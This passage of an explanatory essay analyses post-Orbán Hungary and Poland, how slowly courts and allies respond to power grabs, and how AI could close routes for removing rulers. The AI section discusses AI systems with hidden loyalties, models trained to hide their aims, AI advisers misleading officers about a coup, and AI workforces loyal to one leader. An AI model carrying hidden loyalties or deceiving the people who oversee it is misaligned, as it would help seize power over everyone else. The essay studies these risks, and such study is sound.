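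EU money returned to Poland much sooner than judicial independence did. The Commission unblocked it in February 2024, based on the new government's plans and some early steps. According to The Brussels Times' *EU gives green light for €7.2 billion payment to Poland* (2026), the €7.2 billion payment would bring Poland's total from the recovery fund to €34.15 billion, or 62.4 percent of its plan.

### Hungary since April 2026

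Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, defeated Orbán on April 12, 2026, and took office in May. His party, Tisza, has a two-thirds majority in parliament on its own. The government soon suspended the news service of public television and radio and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had set up to pressure critics. Early constitutional amendments limited prime ministers to eight years and committed Hungary to joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget.

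The best-known holdover was President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024 for a term ending in March 2029. Hungary's president is mostly a figurehead but can send laws to the Constitutional Court, where Orbán's appointees sat. Magyar told Sulyok to resign, and he refused. On July 13, parliament voted 139 to 6 for a constitutional amendment that ended his term, while Fidesz boycotted the session. ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reports that the amendment also reformed the judiciary, created an authority to investigate financial abuses under Orbán, and limited lawmakers to twelve years in parliament. It also requires constitutional judges to retire at 70, which affects some of Orbán's allies.

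Sulyok signed five days later. Xinhua's *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) quotes him as saying that the amendment violated constitutional principles, but that he had no constitutional means of stopping it because parliament had adopted it lawfully. In August, parliament elected Baka, the chief justice whom Orbán had removed, as the new president. By then, the prosecutor general had also resigned under heavy government pressure.

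At the time of the election, the EU was still withholding about €16.4 billion. This consisted of €10 billion from the recovery fund, €4.2 billion suspended under the conditionality regulation and, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary's €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms* (2026), €2.2 billion that depended on academic freedom. In May, Magyar and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on conditions for releasing the money. The member governments released the €4.2 billion on October 13. By then, Hungary said it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). Hungary permanently lost the other €2.1 billion of the original suspension, because the EU cancels commitments that a country can't use within about two years. On November 20, the Commission found that Hungary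 had met all but one of the conditions for the €10 billion. The penalty for the one it missed was expected to be minimal, according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

Article 7 proceedings are as slow to end as to start. The case against Hungary was still open when the European Parliament debated the country on November 24. The EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* argues that the country no longer breaches the EU's values, but Tisza belongs to this center-right group. tportal's *Orban otišao, a pada i najteža mjera EU-a protiv Mađarske* (2026) predicted that the Parliament would end the case in early 2027.

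### The same rule that protected Orbán's changes

Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, points to two differences between Hungary and countries such as Poland. Fidesz used its supermajority and unusually long time in office to build a vast system meant to outlast its rule, so Hungary had more to undo. But Tisza, the new governing party, has far more power to undo that system because it also has a supermajority and governs without coalition partners.

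| | Hungary | Poland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years in power before defeat | 16 | 8 |
| Could the old government amend the constitution? | Yes, for most of that time | No |
| Can the new one? | Yes | No |
| The president after the change | Parliament replaced him in four months | Two successive opponents of the government |
| Constitutional court in December 2026 | Many of Orbán's judges remain, with a new retirement age | Rival claims about who may sit |

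A two-thirds rule entrenches whatever the last supermajority did until someone wins another. In Hungary, that takes 133 of the 199 seats. If Tisza had won 130, Magyar would still have been prime minister, but Sulyok could have stayed until 2029, Tisza could not have changed the cardinal laws, and Hungary might have looked a lot like Poland. Losing a few more districts would probably have been enough to produce that result.

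Fidesz itself made such a landslide more likely. It had designed electoral rules that turn a clear lead in votes into a huge lead in seats, presumably assuming it would always be ahead. Poland's proportional system makes a two-thirds majority very hard for any party to win. That stopped Law and Justice from rewriting the constitution, and it now stops Tusk's coalition from repairing the damage by changing the constitution.

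Supermajority rules can do harm even though opponents who win a large enough majority can use them too. They protected Fidesz for sixteen years, and a ruler could combine them with an electoral system that never gives opponents a landslide. Anyone judging how reversible a government's changes are should ask how likely its opponents are to reach the required majority, as well as how large that majority is.

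### Speed, a comeback and the rules

Szelényi says the new government faces a "post-illiberal trilemma". The government wants to reverse the damage quickly, prevent a populist comeback, and strictly observe constitutional norms, but each goal conflicts with the others. For example, waiting for Orbán's appointees to finish their terms respects the rules but gives Fidesz time to recover, while removing them at once sets a precedent that the next government could follow.

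Poland's government has faced the same conflict with fewer votes. In December 2023, it used company law to dismiss the managers of public television and radio, bypassing the media council that Law and Justice had created. Later, arguing that the Tribunal was no longer lawfully composed, it stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings, as Law and Justice had done in 2016. Both moves were fast, but even legal experts who disliked Law and Justice questioned the first. When the governing coalition has passed bills through the ordinary procedure, the president has usually been able to stop them.

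Tisza can move fast and still follow the procedure, since it can amend the constitution. Its actions would then be lawful, but they may not respect the principles behind the law. Ending Sulyok's term by constitutional amendment is close to what Fidesz did to Baka, and a retirement age that forces out the other side's judges also resembles Fidesz's methods. Sulyok's case differs from Baka's because a chief justice needs a secure term in order to rule against the government, while a president holds a political office, and because Magyar had promised voters that he would remove Sulyok. But a future majority could cite the same precedent even if it hadn't campaigned on such a removal.

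Fidesz goes much further. Its parliamentary leader, Gergely Gulyás, said that the July amendment undermined the rule of law and restricted democracy, and party supporters called Magyar's rule a tyranny. The new term limit was about to end Gulyás's own career in parliament, and it falls hardest on Fidesz because its leaders have sat there for decades. Orbán posted a picture of Magyar with the dates 1990 to 2026, as if on the gravestone of Hungarian democracy. In the European Parliament, Fidesz's allies in the Patriots for Europe group accused the government of authoritarian methods. Pester Lloyd's *Brüssel stützt den Umbau des ungarischen Staates* (2026) reports that the Commission still rated the reforms positively and pointed to the rule-of-law procedures already under way and to the fight against corruption.

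The government's own conduct is better evidence than the judgment of the Commission or Fidesz. The Commission isn't neutral, since it had spent years in conflict with Orbán and had just agreed on a deal with his successor. Fidesz lacks credibility because it used a supermajority in the same way for far longer. The government has limited how long its own leaders can serve, and it has promised a new constitution that voters would have to approve in a referendum, with direct elections for president. But one party, Tisza, now controls the constitution, the presidency and most senior appointments, and its main opponents boycott important votes. The charge of authoritarianism will look weak if Tisza gives up some of that power before the next election, but by December 2026 it had been in office for only seven months, which is too soon to tell.

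### How much EU pressure contributed

Nobody has measured how many votes either government lost because of the withheld money. The €16.4 billion withheld from Hungary was about 8 percent of the country's annual economic output, though it would have been paid over several years. The economy was stagnating, and Magyar promised to get the money released. By withholding it, the EU had given voters a concrete reason to change the government.

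Accounts of the defeat put other causes first. Carothers calls corruption a primary reason for Fidesz's loss of support, and credits independent journalists and civic groups with exposing it. Szelényi names Orbán's thirst for power, his aggressive foreign policy and the faltering economy. Hungarian inflation had passed 25 percent by January 2023, only weeks after the EU suspended the funds, so the suspension can't have caused that inflation. In the November debate, the Irish minister who spoke for the EU's member governments attributed the change to the people's resilience, according to Tageblatt's *Ungarn ein halbes Jahr nach den Wahlen* (2026).

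In Poland, Tusk also campaigned on unblocking EU money. But inflation had reached 18 percent, and many younger and female voters were angry about a 2020 ruling by the captured Tribunal that banned almost all abortions. Capturing the court may therefore have helped Law and Justice lose.

The EU's subsidies may well have done more to keep Orbán in power before 2022 than its later pressure did to remove him. They were worth several percent of Hungary's economic output in many of his years in office, and companies close to his party won a good share of the contracts. EU membership may also have discouraged the Hungarian and Polish governments from jailing their main rivals or canceling elections, but two cases can't show what either would have done outside the EU.

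The withheld money had its clearest effect after the elections, when Hungary's new government, facing an August 31 deadline to meet its recovery-fund conditions, rewrote more than 100 laws within months. The funds worked better as a reward for a government that wanted to reform than as a punishment for one that didn't.

### What Orbán's defeat implies for other regimes

In September 2022, the European Parliament declared that Hungary had become an "electoral autocracy", meaning a country that holds elections without the conditions that make them fair. Voters later removed Orbán, which many people had taken such labels to rule out, and he handed over power within a month of the election. A captured court, a friendly broadcaster and districts drawn to favor the ruling party are therefore not enough to show that a regime can no longer be reversed by ordinary procedure, even after sixteen years.

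The case is much weaker evidence about how likely such reversals are. Orbán ran four times under his own electoral rules and lost on the fourth attempt. If his chance of defeat was the same each time, three wins followed by a loss are only about two and a half times as likely with a 25 percent chance of defeat as with a 5 percent chance. Someone who had thought his defeat unlikely therefore has only modest reason to change that view.

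Luck also played a part, since the election result was partly due to a split in the ruling elite that nobody had forecast. In February 2024, Hungary's then-president, Katalin Novák, resigned over a pardon she had given to a man who helped cover up child abuse. Magyar, whose former wife had countersigned the pardon as justice minister, publicly broke with the party that week and became its most dangerous opponent. Before then, no opposition politician had come close to beating Orbán.

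Voters could use that luck only because officials still counted the votes and the loser still had to leave. In Venezuela, the opposition published tallies from most polling stations showing that it had won the July 2024 presidential election by a wide margin. The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner anyway, and the army backed him. Orbán had weakened nearly every institution that could criticize him, but he had not built a force that would keep him in office after a defeat.

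## Why do courts, legislatures and allies often respond too late?

The EU took almost eleven years to suspend funding to Hungary after Orbán's government removed the country's chief justice, but other bodies have stopped power grabs within hours. Part of the difference is the reaction lag, the time others need to notice a power grab, agree that it is a breach, decide on a response and enforce it. A ruler who can complete a power grab within that time has a big advantage. Researchers have studied this advantage mainly in disputes over land.

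### Taking first and leaving others to respond

A fait accompli is a gain taken before others can respond, so they must either accept it or take on the burden of reversing it. Suppose an army occupies a disputed island overnight. The day before, the other side could have protected its claim by putting a few soldiers there. Now it has to start a fight to get the island back. *Salami Tactics* (2021) quotes the scholars Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing on this reversal: "The former defender is now the potential challenger".

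States gain territory by fait accompli far more often than by making threats, according to the political scientist Dan Altman's *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015). His 2017 article counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a state coerced another into handing over territory. About two-thirds of the land grabs targeted a gray area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries, where the other side had less reason to go to war. But miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which describes his new book on 175 attempts at conquest.

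Ahmer Tarar argued in 2016 that a commitment problem can keep two sides from striking a bargain instead of one resorting to a fait accompli, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a site about security policy. In a commitment problem, one side can't credibly promise how it will behave later. A fait accompli doesn't have to involve troops, according to the same article, which gives the example of Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956.

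The same logic applies fairly well to power within a country. A president who wants to replace the election commission normally needs parliament's votes. If she replaces it by decree, her opponents then need votes, a court order or mass protests to restore the old one. Laws also have gray areas, especially clauses on presidential emergency powers. And a commitment problem can push rulers to grab power, because no successor can guarantee that they will stay out of prison after leaving office.

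The analogy is weaker in other respects. An occupied island stays occupied if everyone does nothing, but a decree has no effect until officials and police carry it out. Opponents can therefore sometimes reverse a domestic power grab by refusing to cooperate, which demands much less of them than a war would. On the other hand, a parliament that loses its powers may depend on police who take orders from the president, whereas a state that loses an island still has its own government and army.

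### Where the time goes

Preparations for martial law are harder to notice than a ruler's televised announcement of it. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Seoul sentenced Yoon to 23 years in prison on December 4, 2026, in a case about secret drone flights over Pyongyang. Prosecutors said he had ordered the flights around October 2024, two months before he declared martial law, to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for the declaration. Few South Koreans could have known then what the drones were for.

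People then have to agree that what they have noticed is a breach. This can be the slowest step, because some of them benefit from not agreeing. US law bars most aid to a government after soldiers depose an elected leader, but only once the State Department has determined that this happened. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a guide for American officials, records that the United States took 25 days to apply the restrictions to Burkina Faso in 2022 and 76 days to apply them to Niger in 2023. These delays were partly deliberate, as American officials were trying to bargain with the new rulers. After Sisi's coup in Egypt, the United States avoided making a formal determination at all, to protect its security relationship with the army. Singh, a scholar of coups quoted in Inkstick's *When Putsch Comes to Shove Part I*, thinks that such fears for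 security relationships have made the penalties for coups weak and inconsistent.

Institutions are slow to decide for different reasons. A legislature has to meet and assemble a majority. South Korea's parliament could demand an end to martial law with a majority of its members, but it needed 200 of 300 votes to impeach President Yoon. His party boycotted the first impeachment vote on December 7, 2024, which failed because only 195 members took part. A week later, 204 voted in favor.

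A court can't act until someone brings a case, and then it has to hear both sides. South Korea's Constitutional Court took 111 days to rule on an impeachment motion, after holding 11 hearings and questioning 16 witnesses, according to Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). Courts can be much faster when the facts aren't in dispute. In February 2024, President Macky Sall of Senegal postponed an election shortly before the vote, and the Constitutional Council overturned the delay 12 days later.

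Allies have to consult one another. Even the ideal timetable in the Council on Foreign Relations' guide gives American officials up to three days to choose an initial strategy, and another one to four weeks to announce how the restrictions on aid apply. The African Union can suspend a country after a coup, but it gives coup-makers six months to restore constitutional order before imposing targeted sanctions. In Egypt, Sisi took about that long to destroy the Muslim Brotherhood as an organized opposition.

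Courts have the hardest time enforcing their decisions because they have no troops of their own. Poland's government refused to publish rulings it disliked. Won (2025) points out in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* that under South Korea's earlier dictatorships, courts found emergency decrees unconstitutional only after democracy had returned. In 2025, by contrast, the presidential office lowered its flag 20 minutes after the court upheld Yoon's impeachment.

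### Why early acts can settle the outcome

Delay matters partly because a power grab's chance of success usually changes between its first hour and its tenth day. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why in *Seizing Power*. He collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and spent 300 hours interviewing coup participants.

Singh argues that coups are coordination games, though other writers had compared them to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, which the more popular side wins. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of such games as situations where everyone "has an incentive to do what others are doing". Officers mostly want to avoid a civil war and avoid being on the losing side, so they join whichever side they expect the others to join. A false claim of victory can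 therefore come true. So Singh thinks that plotters who seize a broadcasting station should spend little time justifying themselves and should instead announce that they have already won and that the rest of the army is with them.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 1 and being on the losing side at −1, and gets an extra benefit v from staying loyal to the constitution. If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining it is worth 2p − 1 on average, and staying loyal is worth 1 − 2p + v. The officer joins if

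p > 1/2 + v/4

An officer with no attachment to the constitution (v = 0) joins the coup once it looks more likely to succeed than fail. An officer with v = 1 dislikes the coup but will still join if its chance of success seems better than 75 percent. No broadcast can persuade an officer with v of 2 or more to join.

Singh's interviews suggest that v is usually small, since most of the officers he met in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and gives examples where loyalty mattered more. In July 1944, German officers trying to overthrow Hitler told colleagues that the whole army had joined them, but the plot collapsed when it became clear that he was alive. In Japan in February 1936, some undecided officers seemed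 ready to join a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to put it down. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that in one of Singh's own cases, loyal mid-level officers ended the coup attempt by arresting the plotters.

Orbach also doubts that a single broadcast is still enough. The plotters in Turkey in 2016 seized a major television station, but Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. I think the objections limit Singh's theory more than they refute it. Expectations mattered in all of these cases, but it was hard to make people disbelieve some facts, such as that a dictator was still alive.

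The same logic helps people who respond quickly. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, by Singh's account, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters in the Russian parliament. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and much of the army that officers were abandoning the plotters. The plotters then lost confidence that their troops would obey and canceled the assault. A parliamentary vote or a foreign statement can therefore matter even if nobody can enforce it, because it changes what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. But the Council on Foreign Relations warns that declaring a coup too early can turn an unstable attempt into a fait accompli.

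### Seoul and Lima in hours, Tunis in months

Yoon declared martial law at 10:23 p.m., and the main opposition party called an emergency session of parliament 17 minutes later, according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. The leader of Yoon's own party, Han Dong-hoon, joined the call. Lawmakers climbed walls to get past the police, while Yoon told commanders to break down the doors before enough members had arrived. Parliament voted to lift martial law at 1:03 a.m. and Yoon conceded at 4:29, according to Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos*. Lawmakers needed only one vote, and no trial, because the constitution obliges a president to lift martial law when a majority in parliament demands it.

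On the morning of December 7, 2022, Peru's President Castillo announced that he was dissolving Congress, which was already due to debate his impeachment that afternoon. Michigan Public's *From president to prisoner* (2022) suggests that he might have survived the impeachment. After the announcement, ministers began to resign, the armed forces and police issued a joint statement that they would uphold the constitutional order, and 101 of the 130 members of Congress voted to remove him, 14 more than needed. Police arrested him within hours.

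On July 25, 2021, Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, also went on television to announce that he was dismissing the prime minister and suspending parliament for 30 days under an emergency article of the constitution. Soldiers kept lawmakers out of the parliament building that night, while crowds celebrated in the streets. The constitution let lawmakers ask a constitutional court to review the emergency after 30 days, but the politicians had never agreed on its judges, so the court didn't exist. Tunisia's lawmakers took eight months to hold a vote like the one South Korea's held in less than three hours. In March 2022, more than half of them met online and voted to cancel the emergency measures, and Saied dissolved parliament the same day.

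In both of the fast cases, the ruler broke the rules openly, opponents had a legal procedure they could use at once, and some of the ruler's own allies deserted him. Most importantly, the armed forces were not committed to him. Fujimori's 1992 self-coup succeeded because he was sure of the army's support, according to LatinNews. South Korea's Constitutional Court found that parliament could vote so quickly only because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Speed may therefore have mattered less than it seems. Still, if Singh is right that soldiers hesitate partly because they see others resisting, a fast response can help cause the hesitation it depends on.

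### Two regional ultimatums

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has tried to reverse power grabs by threatening to send troops. President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia rejected his election defeat on December 9, 2016. The winner, Adama Barrow, took his oath in neighboring Senegal on January 19, 2017, and ECOWAS troops entered the Gambia that day. The Gambian army chief had said that his soldiers would not fight them. Jammeh went into exile on January 21, six weeks after rejecting the result.

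ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, responded faster to the coup in Niger but failed to reverse it. Soldiers detained President Mohamed Bazoum on July 26, 2023, and four days later ECOWAS gave them a week to restore him or face possible military action. The deadline passed on August 6. ECOWAS then ordered its standby force to prepare but never invaded.

In Niger, the delay came entirely in the last stage. The coup-makers held Bazoum, controlled the army and could expect help from Mali and Burkina Faso, whose military rulers said they would treat an invasion as a war against themselves. Nigeria would have supplied many of the troops, but its Senate opposed using them. The Gambia, by contrast, is a small country almost surrounded by Senegal, and Barrow was free to ask for help. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that military threats tend to succeed only when backed by action, often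 with ground troops. An ultimatum that lapses may be worse than none, because anyone still undecided sees that the new rulers have survived it.

Allies can respond within hours if the incumbent is still holding out. When soldiers tried to overthrow President Patrice Talon of Benin in 2025, he escaped capture and loyal troops kept control of key institutions. Nigeria bombed the plotters' positions at his request, and the coup collapsed the same day.

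### Adding up the four stages

Suppose Ilse Maro of Velmara signs a decree that moves the national police from the interior ministry to her own office, and publishes it in an appendix to a budget document. The table shows how long each stage of the constitutional court's response might take. The times are invented but plausible, except for the time to decide, which is the 111 days South Korea's court took in its longest impeachment case. The last column shows how long each stage took in South Korea.

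| Stage | Velmara's court | South Korea's parliament |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | 14 days, until a journalist reads the appendix | None, as Yoon spoke on television |
| Agreeing that it is a breach | 30 days, until enough lawmakers sign a complaint | 17 minutes |
| Deciding | 111 days | 2 hours and 23 minutes |
| Enforcing | 25 days, until the police return to the ministry | 3 hours and 26 minutes |
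| Total | 180 days | About 6 hours |

If Maro needs 18 months to consolidate power, as Hitler did, the ruling takes effect with about a year to spare. If she needs 18 days, she finishes before anyone files the case. A faster court wouldn't be enough by itself, because even with a ruling in one week instead of 111 days, the four stages would still take 76 days. They would have to go ten times as fast overall, or some of them would have to overlap. No ruler in the historical cases above consolidated power in 18 days, though AI might make that possible.

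Even the 18-month comparison overstates the time available, because a response must come before the people who would carry it out lose their power. In Germany, a response that took 180 days would have come after both the Enabling Act and the ban on other parties, although Hindenburg could still have dismissed Hitler.

Countries can shorten the lag by deciding part of their response in advance. For land disputes, Altman's slides for NSI (2018), a research firm, recommend tripwires, such as the Western troops in West Berlin. The troops were too few to hold the city, but an attack on them would probably have drawn in the United States. He considers tripwires much more reliable than clearly declaring what one will defend. France's constitution contains something like a legal tripwire. When a president takes emergency powers, parliament meets automatically, and the president can't dissolve the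 National Assembly while using them. Tunisia's constitution also required parliament to stay in session during an emergency, but soldiers still stopped lawmakers at the gates.

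## Which AI capabilities and institutional changes would close the routes of removal?

Closing a route of removal usually takes both a technical capability and an institutional change that lets the ruler use it. President Saied needed soldiers willing to turn lawmakers away from Tunisia's parliament. With armed robots, he would have needed only a few operators, but the state would first have had to buy the robots and put them under his orders.

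| Route | Capability | Institutional change | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal of orders | Machines and software that do the work of soldiers, police and officials | One person commands them, and no other office can overrule that person | Armed robots exist, mostly with human operators. A robot army is conjecture. |
| Elite splits | Surveillance of insiders, and AI that can replace them | The security services answer only to the ruler | Surveillance exists. Replacing the inner circle is conjecture. |
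| Mass protest and strikes | Mass surveillance and automated labor | Police can use any data they like, and the state no longer lives off workers' taxes | Surveillance exists. People still do most physical work. |
| Elections | Automated voter rolls and vote counts | The ruler controls the election commission | Rulers have captured commissions without AI. |
| Courts and legislatures | None needed, though loyal software would make rulings easier to ignore | The ruler controls appointments or holds emergency powers | Common without AI |
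| Outside pressure | A lasting lead in military and economic AI | The ruler controls the leading developers and their chips | No country has a lead that large. |
| Death | AI that pursues the ruler's goals afterwards, or a much longer life | Successors cannot change the AI's instructions | Conjecture |

### Who would gain power over whom

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors for AI-enabled coups, each of which would give power to different people: AI workforces loyal only to institutional leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful systems.

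The head of an institution, such as a president, general or chief executive, who replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that person gains power over everyone who used to work there. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, an army that fears a foreign rival hurries to buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which the robots should obey if the two conflict.

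Hidden loyalties would give power to someone outside the chain of command. An army might buy AI systems that seem to serve it but secretly serve an executive at the company that built them. By 2025, researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues considered this deception basic and easy to discover. They worry more about a future company where AI does most of the research, because few people there would be able to notice a hidden loyalty, and each generation of systems could pass it to the next.

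Exclusive access to the best AI models gives a few people power over everyone else. Access could become exclusive if rising costs drive some developers out of the market, or if executives restrict the best models to themselves. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, but three companies can still keep one another in check.

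The risk factors also strengthen each other. For example, an executive whose AI staff openly obeys only him could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the company's products. Loyal workforces and hidden loyalties become dangerous to a state mainly once its army or government relies on AI, whereas exclusive access could help a small group even before then. All three depend on AI far more capable than what existed in 2025, when Davidson and colleagues wrote. Davidson and colleagues argue that such coups are possible, but they don't show that anyone is preparing one.

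Hidden loyalties are also a problem for rulers. A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines he can't inspect no longer has to fear a mutiny, but he has to trust whoever built the machines.

### What armed robots can do so far

Ukraine's ground robots had completed more than 100,000 frontline missions by August 20, 2026, according to Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026). Most of the robots carry supplies or wounded soldiers. In one brigade with its own robot battalion, only 2 percent of the tasks were combat.

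*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators killed five Russian soldiers with three aerial drones and two ground robots, without sending in infantry. People still controlled all five machines. Aerial drones on both sides increasingly work without an operator, but ground robots have trouble navigating churned-up land. Paved streets in a capital would be easier to navigate, but a force that seized a capital would also have to search buildings, arrest people and tell officials from bystanders, which is harder than shooting at a trench.

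Robot operators can refuse orders, as soldiers can, but an army of robots needs fewer operators than a human army needs soldiers, so a ruler has fewer people to win over. However, robots don't have to centralize command. Bidochko cites Ukrainian officers who found that ground robots, and the shared live view of the battlefield that came with them, let junior officers make more decisions themselves.

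The United States is now building a single headquarters for its drones, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan in September 2026, and a November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the command's start date, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes no legislation. The command's purpose is foreign war. But it would put drones now scattered across the armed services under one four-star officer, so fewer commanders would have to agree before anyone could misuse the drones.

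President Trump had already directed the military and the security agencies in June to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). It is hard to measure how far that adoption has gone. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A law that capped the autonomous share of an army would have to define the term.

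### Could the machines or their makers refuse?

AI systems might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than soldiers, who often wait to see whether others refuse. Developers could train an AI system to refuse a coup order whatever other systems do.

Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law, but they see two difficulties. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities disagree about what is lawful, and a ruler could use AI to write a convincing justification for an order. Commanders may also not want weapons that overrule them. Military AI systems in 2025 simply followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping them within the law.

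Another difficulty is that copies of one AI system tend to make the same decision. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of ten officers, each with an independent 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If ten copies of an AI system with the same 20 percent chance of refusing replace them, and all the copies decide alike, the chance of any refusal is only 20 percent. Real officers influence one another, so the true gap is smaller, and good training could push the system's chance of refusing close to 100 percent. But if a ruler found an order that one copy accepted, the other copies would accept it too. An army that bought systems from several developers would be less exposed to this risk.

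AI companies can also refuse, and one did in 2026. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon prohibited the use of its AI, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth demanded on February 24 that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

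Courts have disagreed about whether he could do this. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation unlawful retaliation and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She did not decide whether a company's choices about how people use its technology are themselves protected speech (Guariglia 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its built-in restrictions and the contract dispute (ABC News 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge replied that the law doesn't count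 a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk. The August ruling remained in effect, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case.

The dispute shows that a supplier's refusal may only delay a government that can buy from someone else, though it was over contract terms and neither side was preparing a coup. Refusal would matter much more if all the capable suppliers refused, or if the courts protected those that did. A "lawful use" limit protects people less when a ruler can change the law or declare an emergency.

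### Officials, courts and ballots

Officials can obstruct a ruler by working slowly, leaking documents or asking for written orders. Software that replaced them would do none of this unless someone designed it to.

So far, governments mostly use AI to help their staff. Nextgov reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon's AI platform had almost 1.7 million users, which means the staff are still there. But a year earlier, it had reported that the Trump administration hoped AI could make up for staffing losses, which is closer to replacement. In October 2026, the Pentagon launched a pilot program in which AI helps manage its classification of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Classification affects what lawmakers and journalists can learn. Automating it could get documents released sooner, or it could mean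 that fewer people see a document that somebody wants to hide.

More administrative labor also lets a ruler use existing law more fully. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. A tax office that can audit only 1 percent of businesses has to choose which ones, and its choices can look suspicious. With cheap AI labor, it could audit every business, then prosecute only the owners who fund the opposition.

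Rulers can capture courts without AI. Fidesz and Law and Justice did it through appointments, and Saied ruled for months under an emergency article. AI would matter more when a court that is still independent decides against the ruler. Poland's government could ignore rulings because officials went along. Software would make this easier if it put the president's instructions first, and harder if it automatically obeyed court orders. A ruler who controls procurement can influence whose orders the designers rank highest.

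The same is true of elections. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about a head of state replacing the staff of an electoral commission, since the commission exists to check people in power. Venezuela's opposition could show that Maduro had lost because its volunteers had collected printed tallies at polling stations. If software counted the votes and left no paper record, nobody could prove a result that way. This is conjecture for now, since most democracies still use paper ballots and human counters. Switching to software would also require a change in election law, which people could see coming.

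Opponents would have AI too. In Velmara, if anyone had asked, a chatbot could have found President Maro's police decree in minutes instead of two weeks. 80,000 Hours suggests that smarter consumer models could even out differences in people's abilities, but elections might still be too infrequent to influence a government during very fast change.

### Surveillance against crowds and plotters

Mass surveillance used to require many people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. AI can already transcribe calls, summarize messages and recognize faces at a small fraction of the cost of using people.

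States were using some of these tools against protesters before the newest models existed. Police in Moscow have used face recognition in the metro to detain people who had attended protests. Chinese police used phone location data to trace people who had been near demonstrations against COVID restrictions in several cities in November 2022. The surveillance did not prevent these protests, and China's government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The Stasi's surveillance did not save East Germany's government either. Surveillance works better against people who have to organize in advance than against a crowd that forms in an afternoon.

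Plots inside a regime need advance organization. Rulers have long bugged their generals, and AI could let them listen to every officer all the time. Reliably identifying the plotters is harder. Suppose five of an army's 50,000 officers are plotting, and an AI system correctly classifies 99 percent of both plotters and loyal officers. It will probably flag all five plotters, along with about 500 loyal officers. A ruler who dismisses everyone flagged loses 1 percent of the officer corps and frightens the rest, which some rulers would accept. A more careful ruler needs trustworthy people, or trustworthy AI, to investigate each name.

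AI could also change what officers believe about each other. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser for strategy. Whoever controlled the adviser could make each officer think that the others supported a coup. Seizing a broadcasting station works in much the same way in Singh's account of coups, but officers might trust the AI adviser more.

Better information would also help rulers avoid mistakes like Pinochet's decision to hold the 1988 vote, which he lost. But surveillance only helps a ruler identify whom to arrest or bribe, and the ruler still needs police who will make the arrests. So it is a weak substitute for loyal forces, though it lets a small loyal force do more.

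### Strikes and taxes

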